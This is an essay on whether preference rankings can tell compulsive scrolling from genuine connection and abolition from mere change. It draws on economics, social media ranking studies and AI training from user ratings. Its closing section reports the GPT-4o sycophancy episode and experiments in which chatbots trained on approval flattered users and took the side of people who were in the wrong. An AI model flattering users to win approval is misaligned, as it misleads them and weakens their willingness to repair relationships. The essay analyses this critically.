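# Can preferences tell compulsive scrolling from genuine connection, or count the abolition of slavery as progress?

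## The argument and the kinds of preference it concerns

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, by a person or by a group. Economists use preferences to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. AI companies use preferences to train chatbots and to decide what appears in a social media feed. For about fifty years, some philosophers and economists have objected that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, and some AI researchers have recently made the same objection.

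The recent version of the argument relies largely on two examples. In the first, one person scrolls compulsively through a feed and another uses the same app to keep up a friendship, and both choose the app over putting the phone down. In the second, a society that once accepted slavery comes to reject it, which reverses a preference ranking, but so does a society's decision to stop wearing hats. Critics argue that if preferences are the only evidence, we can't distinguish between the two phone users or between abolition and a change of taste. A preference theorist is anyone who holds that preferences, suitably chosen or corrected, are an adequate basis for judging what is good for people or for society. Preference theorists have answers to both examples, some of them good.

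### What a ranking contains

In the standard theory, a person has a set of options and a relation ≽ over them, where x ≽ y means that she ranks x at least as high as y. Economists usually assume that the relation is complete (for any two options, x ≽ y, y ≽ x, or both) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). When the number of options is finite, these two conditions guarantee that there is a utility function u, which gives each option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water represent the same preferences as scores of 900, 2 and −5.

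Theorists can learn somewhat more from preferences if the options include gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that, when preferences over gambles satisfy a few further axioms, a person chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The gaps between utilities are then meaningful because they reflect the risks she would take to get one outcome rather than another, but the utilities still don't show her reasons for preferring it.

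Completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, is questionable. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. But the problems that compulsion and slavery pose for preferences would remain even if everyone had a complete and consistent ranking, so granting completeness does not affect the argument.

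The word "preference" also covers several different things. An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone chooses, and a stated preference from what the person says, such as a rating or a survey answer. A preference can also be a state of mind. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), takes it to be a comparison of options that accounts for everything that matters to the person. Any of these can differ from the others. A man may order cake every Friday, tell his doctor that he prefers fruit, and believe, weighing his health against his enjoyment and the company, that cake once a week is the better plan. His choices are then a better guide to what he thinks than his statement is.

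Zhi-Xuan and colleagues classify preferences a little differently, as dispositions to choose, likings or all-things-considered judgements, and observe that preference is a thin concept in all three senses. Thin concepts, such as good or preferred, only evaluate, while thick concepts, such as cruelty, friendship or dignity, also describe. Calling an act cruel condemns it and also reports that someone inflicted suffering callously or with pleasure. Anthropologists use "thick" in a related way. Clifford Geertz, borrowing from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, pointed out that a wink and a twitch can be the same movement of the eyelid, and that only an account of what the movement means to the people involved can distinguish them.

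### The argument

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper about how to bring both AI systems and institutions into line with what people value. They criticize what they call preferentist modelling of value, by which they mean methods that require preferences to meet formal conditions such as transitivity, and that record nothing about where the preferences came from, what justifies them or what they mean socially.

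Edelman and colleagues object that a preference ordering combines a person's values with her impulse purchases, her addictions and whatever other people have pressed her into. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ordering whether ambition or social pressure drives her. They also object that a ranking leaves out a person's reasons. She may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after her health in order to be there for her children, but the ranking shows only that honesty and health come near the top. Similarly, if one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, a preference-based system can record the two rankings but not the argument between the groups. Such a system would also show the move from accepting slavery to norms of universal dignity as an arbitrary shift, whereas Edelman and colleagues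 think more general moral principles support it.

They argue this in prose. Laid out in premises, the case is roughly:

1. A measure that depends only on a ranking gives the same verdict on any two cases with the same ranking.
2. Compulsive behaviour and valued behaviour can share a ranking.
3. When a ranking reverses, nothing in the old order or the new one shows which was better.
4. So a measure that depends only on rankings can separate neither compulsive behaviour from valued behaviour nor moral progress from mere change.

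Premise 1 is close to a truth of logic, since the same rule gives the same output for the same input. But it also requires that the measure ignore both what the options are and why people rank them as they do. A rule could take a society's ranking and deduct a thousand points whenever slavery comes out on top. It would give the right answer about slavery, but only because its author had already made that judgement. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's rankings into one, call a rule neutral if swapping the names of the options makes no difference. The argument concerns measures that are neutral in this sense.

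Whether compulsion and value correspond to the same preference ranking depends on how much of a person's behaviour the observer looks at. Two people may make the same choices on an app tonight but differ in how much they would pay to have it gone tomorrow. Premise 2 is therefore safe for a single choice or a log of similar choices, but becomes less safe as the record includes more kinds of choices.

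Suppose preferences reverse, as they did over slavery, and an economist scores each period's institutions by the preferences of the people then in power. The slave society and the free society each satisfy their own preferences, so both get the top score. If she scores both periods by the earlier preferences, abolition is a loss, and if she uses the later ones, it is a gain. Always trusting the later preferences, on the ground that people learn, would mean that a society that abolished slavery and then brought it back had progressed twice.

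Edelman and colleagues make a weaker claim than the numbered conclusion. They write that preference models "struggle" to tell progress from arbitrary change, and that preferentist frameworks "tend to" treat any change as equally valid because they do not usually represent the details that would justify one change and not another. They are blunter about revealed preferences, which they say mix together everything that affects behaviour and offer no way to sort it. The wording affects how to test the claim. Saying that preferences "cannot" make these distinctions is nearly trivial for a bare ranking, and for richer uses of preferences a single counterexample would refute it. The claim that they "struggle" is about what happens when people with ordinary data and budgets try to do the sorting, so only a series of cases can settle it.

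### Older versions, and three jobs for a preference

Much of this goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he described how the theory of revealed preference works by definition. If you choose x and reject y, the theorist says you have revealed a preference for x and defines your utility as a number that is higher for x. As long as you are consistent, you will appear to maximise your own utility, whether you are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. The theory explains behaviour by preferences that it defines only by behaviour, and Sen called it a "remarkably mute theory". He still accepted that it has some content, because the demand for consistency has real consequences and observation could in principle refute it.

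In *Rational Fools*, Sen also repeats his argument from *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that the revealed preference approach presumes both too little and too much. It presumes too little because there are sources of information about people's preferences and welfare besides their choices, such as asking them. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. In the essay's best-known passage, Sen complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices, and he says that a person with no use for those distinctions must be a bit of a fool.

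The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2001) wrote in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'* that economics uses preference as the basis for theories of behaviour, of welfare and of rationality. A slightly different division is more useful for the cases of compulsion and slavery. A preference may help to predict what someone will choose, serve as evidence of how well off she is, or justify a verdict such as "this feed is good for her" or "this reform was an improvement".

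The argument doesn't affect the use of preferences to predict behavior, and compulsive users may well be among the easiest people to predict. It somewhat weakens preferences as evidence of welfare, though less than critics sometimes imply, because evidence can be useful without separating every pair of cases. A fever is evidence of infection even though heatstroke also raises the temperature. If most of what people choose does them good, then choice is decent evidence of benefit on average and poor evidence where compulsion is common. The argument is strongest against using preferences to justify a verdict of improvement, because such a verdict needs a reason and a preference ranking doesn't contain one.

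### "Preferences were never meant for that"

Many economists would accept all of this but question its relevance to their work. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer set out this position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that had circulated since 2005. Some researchers in behavioural economics and neuroeconomics (the study of the brain processes behind economic decisions) separate "choice utility", which represents what a person chooses, from "true utility", which would measure how happy those choices make her. Gul and Pesendorfer answer that standard economics needs only the choices. As Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes, they allow that economists may find psychology useful. But they object to treating it as a test that economic models have to pass. On this view, preferences aren't meant to separate compulsion from friendship, so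 their failure to do so isn't a flaw.

Philosophers have since offered more careful versions. Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers critics who say that the theory tacitly relies on mental states, especially the chooser's beliefs. She concedes that the theorist needs some psychology to say which options a person is choosing between, but argues that preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies to Sen's charge of circularity. She argues that a theory can explain by bringing many phenomena under one pattern, without having to identify the cause of each choice.

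Critics dispute these defences even as accounts of economics. Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that an economics built on choice alone is therefore incomplete. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) rejects the recent philosophical defences, including Thoma's and Vredenburgh's.

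Suppose the defenders are right. Then the scrolling example and slavery are no objection to a theory that deals only with choice, but the theory also can't be used to judge whether a feed is good for its users. An economist who relies on Gul and Pesendorfer can't also infer, from the choices alone, that heavy users benefit. Yet economists do draw that sort of inference in welfare economics, which this defense leaves unprotected. Anderson points out that the field defines a person's welfare in terms of the satisfaction of her preferences.

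Outside economics, preferences seem to be used routinely for these larger purposes. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from the field to find out what researchers meant by "values". They started with four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback or preferences, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Of these, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% worked from principles. About 79% neither defined nor described values, and 87% involved utility maximisation. The reviewers judged that 66% of the papers had a thin conception of value and 3% a thick one.

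One of the four starting papers is called *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, so a sample of papers that cite it and its relatives will lean towards preferences. The thin and thick figures are weak, because the reviewers agreed on that question only 53% of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, with a corrected score of 0.37, which is better but still modest. The sample also stops in 2024, and Edelman and colleagues report a more recent shift among AI researchers towards writing values down as text. Even after allowing generously for these problems, there is still a body of work that uses preferences for the job Gul and Pesendorfer never claimed they could do.

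### Describing the options more finely

A preference theorist who does want to judge welfare can make a more ambitious reply by describing the options in more detail. If a platform's log contains the option "an hour in the app", the theorist can split it into "an hour of scrolling, with regret afterwards" and "an hour of talking with a friend". The compulsive user and the sociable one then no longer rank the same thing above putting the phone down, so premise 2 fails. The mathematics doesn't limit how much an option can include. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a utility function can range over whole sequences of events, so it can represent something like the wish to keep a promise, which is hard to express with a simple score for each passing moment.

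This reply is partly right. Describing the options more finely distinguishes the two cases without making either one better. The unhappy user still chose scrolling-with-regret over stopping, and a neutral measure that counts each satisfied preference alike will count her choice the same as her neighbour's. The finer options do allow further comparisons, such as whether she would swap the hour of scrolling for the hour with a friend if both were on offer. If she would, the preference theorist has used preferences to find something real that the coarse log missed. But a person might regret the hour and still choose it from every set of options she was offered. Her choices would then look the same as a contented user's, apart from the word "regret" in the description, and somebody would have to decide that regret counts against an option.

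Edelman and colleagues concede that a preference model could hold the reasons behind a ranking, but say that it would need "impractically large state spaces". For example, ten yes-or-no facts about an hour on the phone (was she tired, did she regret it, did a friend write back) give 1,024 distinct options. Twenty such facts give just over a million options and about 550 billion pairs to compare. If preferences are transitive, a good sorting method would need only some twenty million comparisons, but that is still far too many for a survey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to long lists of comparisons, and add that such a list gives little guidance in new situations.

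In practice, analysts assume some structure. They might suppose that each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which reduces the million options to twenty weights. But this assumption about how the things people care about fit together doesn't come from the choices alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits the purchases values an apple more than an orange. Another assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit perfectly, but only the first helps predict what she will do next.

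Whether choices look consistent depends on how the options are described. A dinner guest might decline the last slice of cake but would have taken a slice if two had been left. His choices look inconsistent if the options are described as "cake or no cake", but they make sense if "the last slice" is treated as a different option from "a slice with another remaining". People think of the second description because they know about manners. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. But if the description may include every detail, no two choices ever concern the same options, no behaviour could count as inconsistent, and the theory loses the testable content that Sen had granted it. Thoma's limited concession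 to psychology is relevant here, since her theorist also has to say what the person takes herself to be choosing between.

Edelman and colleagues go further. They argue that because the possible comparisons are endless, anyone who wants to learn a person's values must choose a few to ask about, and that choice already requires a view of what values are. To find out whether someone has integrity, you might ask how she trades truthfulness against kindness, or whether she keeps promises under pressure, but you would only think of those questions if you knew what integrity was. They conclude that skilled users of preference methods have been relying on thick concepts all along without acknowledging it. They say the same of the standard corrections to preferences, such as setting aside choices influenced by addiction.

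That seems too quick in the case of compulsive scrolling. "With regret afterwards" is an ordinary psychological report that a survey can collect without any theory of friendship or the good life. Descriptions like this can help a preference theorist partly distinguish scrolling from connection, even if the decision to ask about regret took some prior idea of what to look for. Slavery is harder for her. "A plantation whose workers would leave if they could" is also a plain description, but a planter could accept it and still rank the plantation where he had before. "An affront to human dignity" would distinguish abolition from a change of fashion, but dignity is a thick concept, and whoever wrote it into the list of options had already judged that slavery was wrong.

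## Social media feeds that learn from behaviour

Suppose Ruth and Dan each spend 90 minutes a day on the same social media app. They open it at the same time, see the same posts, linger on each equally long and tap the same buttons, so the company's logs for them are identical. Ruth uses the app to keep up with friends who have moved away, and she is usually glad she spent the time. Dan means to stop after half an hour but stays for the full 90 minutes, and is annoyed with himself afterwards.

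The company's ranker, the program that decides the order of posts, learns from logs like these. It predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post and puts those with the best predictions at the top. In April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). Because Ruth's log matches Dan's, any ranker working from these logs has to give them the same scores and the same estimate of how much good the app does them.

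Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, describe the reasoning behind such a system. The company assumes that users want to spend the time they spend watching videos, and that what they want is best for them. One of these assumptions must be wrong for Dan, because either he doesn't really want the last hour or he wants it and it does him no good.

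Real logs are never this alike. Ruth would probably write more comments, and Dan might refresh the page more often. So the practical question is how much more a company would have to learn to tell them apart, and whether that information would still be about their preferences.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly finished the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The model leaves out advertising, which critics of social media often blame because it rewards companies for holding people's attention. Whatever goes wrong in the model therefore comes from treating behaviour as preference.

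Each user in the model has two decision systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current post. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. A session goes like this:

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for what system 1 is likely to do once it is open.
2. The user looks at a post. With probability p, the post appeals to system 1 and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
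3. If the post doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether to carry on.
4. System 2 gets an average value of v from each post until it has had enough. After each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it.
5. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and an unwanted part, in which system 1 keeps going after system 2 has had enough. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each wanted post brings a net gain of v − W and each unwanted post costs W, which gives:

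Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps the user away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose a post takes a minute, a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1, and a wanted post is worth 3. Ruth wants 61 minutes on average (q = 60/61) and overstays by 29 (p = 29/30). Dan wants 30 minutes (q = 29/30) and overstays by 60 (p = 60/61). Both average 90 minutes, but Ruth's benefit is 2 × 61 − 29 = 93, and Dan's is 2 × 30 − 60 = 0. Dan's values of p and q are Ruth's swapped, and swapping them doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so the company couldn't tell which user was which even from a thousand evenings of timing data.

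Dan would also gain zero if the company maximised his time on the app by making posts more moreish and changing nothing else. With no moreishness, he stays 30 minutes and gains 60. If the posts make him overstay by 20 minutes, he stays 50 minutes and gains 40. If he overstays by an hour, he stays 90 minutes and gains nothing, and he quits if the posts get any more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when only moreishness varies, the content that keeps people longest leaves them no better off than if they had never opened the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

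Sessions also get longer when the company finds posts that are more valuable and that people want more of, and then users benefit. Average session length rises in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell which has happened. Posts can also become both more moreish and more valuable, in which case users gain from the extra time up to a point and lose after it.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or people may want more of it while getting less from each piece. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, which wastes people's time even though nobody watches it compulsively. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to the best a platform could do for its users.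 Revealed preferences therefore work well for some content, but a platform can't tell from session lengths which content that is.

The model probably understates how bad compulsive use can get. System 2 decides whether to open the app and foresees what will happen, so nobody in the model ends up worse off on average than if they had stayed away. The model doesn't fit a man who picks up his phone fifty times a day against his better judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness leaves out part of addiction, such as how past use changes the way using and abstaining feel later, and leave habit formation to future work.

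### What the platform would have to know

To tell Ruth from Dan, the company needs to know p, q and v for the content it shows them, but it can't observe them directly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to infer them. The simplest is to ask people after a session how happy they are with the time they spent, and see how their answers change with session length. With the numbers above and honest answers, Ruth's reported satisfaction would keep rising with session length, while Dan's would rise up to about an hour and then fall.

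A company can also track how many users open the app. If that number falls while sessions get longer, the content is probably becoming more moreish. Or the company can add a reminder to take a break, which gives system 2 a chance to end the session. A reminder at a random minute would reach Dan in the unwanted part of his session about two times in three, and Ruth about one time in three. If many users leave when the reminder appears, or more of them turn reminders on as the company optimises for engagement, that is evidence that the feed is keeping people longer than they'd like. Autoplay can test types of content in a similar way. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

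All of these except the survey record what people choose, which helps the preference theorist. When Ruth and Dan see a reminder, or are offered a limit on their own use, as people have been in some experiments, their choices start to differ.

The extra choices still need interpreting. People might leave at a reminder because it broke their concentration, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that conclusions of this kind rest on the designer's intuition about what a feature does to users and "cannot be inferred from data alone". The model also assumes from the start that system 2's preferences are the ones that count. That is probably right for Dan, who is annoyed with himself, but a person who thinks unplanned pleasure is half the point of an evening might score the same hour differently. Minimising the time people regret spending on the app would not work either, because someone who never opens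 it has no such time to regret, even if she missed an hour with friends by staying away.

### Facebook's attempt to rank for connection

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to its News Feed that sounds like an answer to this problem. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Fortune (2018) reported that time spent on Facebook would probably fall as a result. A few months later the head of News Feed, Adam Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, described the aim as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation", which is close to the distinction between Ruth and Dan.

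The company then needed something it could measure. Facebook already ranked posts by signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In the January announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Mosseri said the feed would now also prioritise posts that start conversations and meaningful interactions between people, by predicting which posts a user might want to interact with. Facebook gave few details of how it would decide what was meaningful.

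Counting comments captures some information that counting minutes misses. If Dan only watches videos and Ruth writes to her friends, a ranker that favours conversation will treat them differently, and probably in the right direction. But "meaningful interaction" is a thick concept, and a comment count doesn't capture it. Two old friends discussing a new baby and two strangers trying to humiliate each other over immigration might both exchange forty comments. People can also argue online compulsively, long after they wish they had stopped. Edelman and colleagues describe how the wish for connection degrades as it passes up through an organisation, becoming engagement in the recommender system, daily active users at the company and quarterly revenue in the market. Facebook's change tried to improve the first of these steps, but it used another measure of engagement.

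### Asking Twitter users what they want to see

Twitter's ranker also relied partly on predicted replies and retweets, so an audit of it gives some idea of what such signals favour, although on a different platform. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users in the United States through an online crowd-working site and ran the audit over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a purely chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

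The study gives its results in standard deviations, which measure a difference against the normal spread of the answers. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24) than the chronological ones. They also made readers angrier (0.27), slightly happier (0.12) and more negative about the other political side (0.17). Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75.

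Overall, participants said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Revealed and stated preferences therefore conflict on politics but roughly agree over the whole feed. The audit supports the critics on political anger, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking gave people a feed they disliked.

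Milli and colleagues next tried ranking by stated preference. They took the twenty or so tweets that each participant had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. The new feed was happier than Twitter's and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less partisan and contained less political hostility, but nearly all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as in Twitter's feed. After reading the new feed, participants did not feel significantly different about the two political sides than they did after reading Twitter's.

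When tweets had tied scores, Milli and colleagues broke the tie in favour of the less hostile one instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. Most people would accept that a less hostile feed is better, but the researchers had to supply that judgement because it didn't come from the participants' answers. The tie-break applies only when those answers produce a tie, so it overrides nobody's stated preference and seems a fairly unintrusive way to add an outside value to a preference-based system.

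The re-ranking was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranker had picked. A real platform might have plenty of civil posts from the other side that people would be happy to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Some of the practical obstacles may be smaller than they look. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can help to retain users. But people answer these surveys much less often than they click, so engagement still dominates most feeds.

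A more basic limitation for studying compulsive use is that the audit asked about tweets one at a time. Dan may sincerely want to see every post in his feed and still wish he had stopped scrolling sooner, just as someone can like each potato chip and wish they had stopped at ten. Researchers can use questions about single posts to identify content that people dislike but get drawn into anyway, such as a political row, but not to identify when in the evening Dan had seen enough.

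### Recommending what people ideally want

A platform could instead ask people what they would like to want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a person's actual preferences from her ideal preferences, the ones she wishes she had. Someone might be drawn to sensational opinion pieces but wish she preferred careful political reporting. An ideal preference is close to what philosophers call a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on.

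The researchers began with a training study in which 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants said how much they actually wanted to read it, how much they would ideally want to read it, and how likely they would be to read it now or save it for later. The researchers trained models on these answers to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles from people's "read now" and "save for later" ratings of the other 42. The predictions were decent but far from perfect. The article that a model ranked first was among the person's real top three out of ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by guessing.

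In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the ten articles they hadn't seen. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive the article the models predicted they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the actual and ideal groups for whom the two predictions picked different articles. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so that the later ratings wouldn't come only from people who had been keen to read it.

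| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

These results are encouraging for preference theorists. The models that predicted ideal preferences and those that predicted actual ones used the same "read now" and "save for later" ratings, and differed only in which of the two questions they had learned to answer. The system tended to recommend personal finance tips to people's ideal selves and a celebrity paternity scandal to their actual selves. Nobody had to tell it that the tips were more worthwhile, because it learned the difference from what people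 said they would like to want.

I am cautious about applying this to a real feed. In a check on the training data, articles picked for ideal preferences scored about 15 points higher on a 100-point scale of ideal wanting than those picked for actual preferences, and only about 4 points lower on actual wanting, so people gave up very little. A platform with millions of videos can find some that are far harder to resist than any of ten news articles, and people might have to give up much more there. The gain in willingness to pay was also only 35 cents a month. And participants who said that a finance article had left them better off may have said what they thought a sensible person would say.

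The results also conflict. People enjoyed the ordinary recommender's actual-preference articles more, but felt better off after the ideal-preference ones. Which recommender did better therefore depends on whether the measure is enjoyment or people's own judgement of how they spent their time. Willingness to pay was slightly higher for the ideal one, but that settles the question only for someone who already accepts willingness to pay as a measure of benefit.

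Sgarro and Ramachandran doubt that self-reports are much better than clicks. An agreeable person, or one who has got used to a bad situation, may give the same rating as someone who is much better served, and apps now ask for feedback so often that people answer without reflecting. They would rather judge platforms by what Amartya Sen calls capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be. They think the endless feed makes the scroller less free, because personalisation keeps narrowing what he sees and he has few other platforms to go to. But Ruth has the same feed and the same few alternatives. If she has a capability that Dan lacks, it is the ability to put the phone down when she has had enough. The obvious way for a company to test whether Dan can do this is to offer him a way to stop and see whether he takes it.

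## AI assistants trained on users' approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. A user taps a thumbs-up, or a paid rater picks the better of two replies, and both are stated preferences. On social media, surveys picked up some of what clicks missed, so one might hope that an assistant trained on ratings would do better than a feed trained on behaviour.

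### How ratings become a reward

Companies usually begin with pairs of answers. In the standard method, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe, people compare two answers to the same request, and the company trains a second program, the preference model, on their choices. This model gives any answer a a score r(a), called its reward. The company then adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The usual assumption linking scores to ratings is:

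P(a rated above b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

This probability is the logistic function of the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the actual ratings as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a request for feedback on a short story, and 73 prefer the reply that gushes over the story to the one that lists its faults. Another 100 compare two replies to a question about a broken spreadsheet, and 73 prefer the one that fixes it. In both cases, the difference in score that best fits a 73–27 split is ln(73/27), or about 1, so training encourages the assistant to gush over the story as much as it encourages it to fix the spreadsheet.

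Unlike Ruth's and Dan's identical logs, praise and a repaired formula are different text. The preference model takes that text as input, so it can learn to score them differently, but it will score flattery lower only if the raters do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the comparisons also don't record why someone preferred an answer or how strongly. The gap would still be 1 if the 73 people who liked the gushing reply liked it only slightly and a few of the other 27 badly needed to know that the story wasn't ready.

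### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

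OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and had also changed memory and how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

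Before launching the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they used it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and launched the update, which it later said was the wrong call. It now says it will block a launch because of such qualitative warnings even when the user data look good.

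This is a strong example for critics of preferences, but it has limits. OpenAI's account contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from the other changes. User feedback was also among the signals that staff monitored in the two days after release, when they realised something was wrong. Users expressed preferences both in the trial and after launch, and the later preferences may have helped to correct the earlier ones.

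### Do people rate highly what harms them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiments. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts in which Reddit users described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder quotes an exchange about someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

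Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on seven-point scales.

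| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying its supposed author (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

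People therefore gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, but in the same direction. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery swayed their judgement just as much.

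However, the study compared a flattering chatbot with a harsh one. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified and the other to treat them as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable". The result therefore doesn't show that people would prefer flattery to tactful, candid advice. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who left feeling more justified may have been right. The experiments also measured people's intentions just afterwards, not what they later did.

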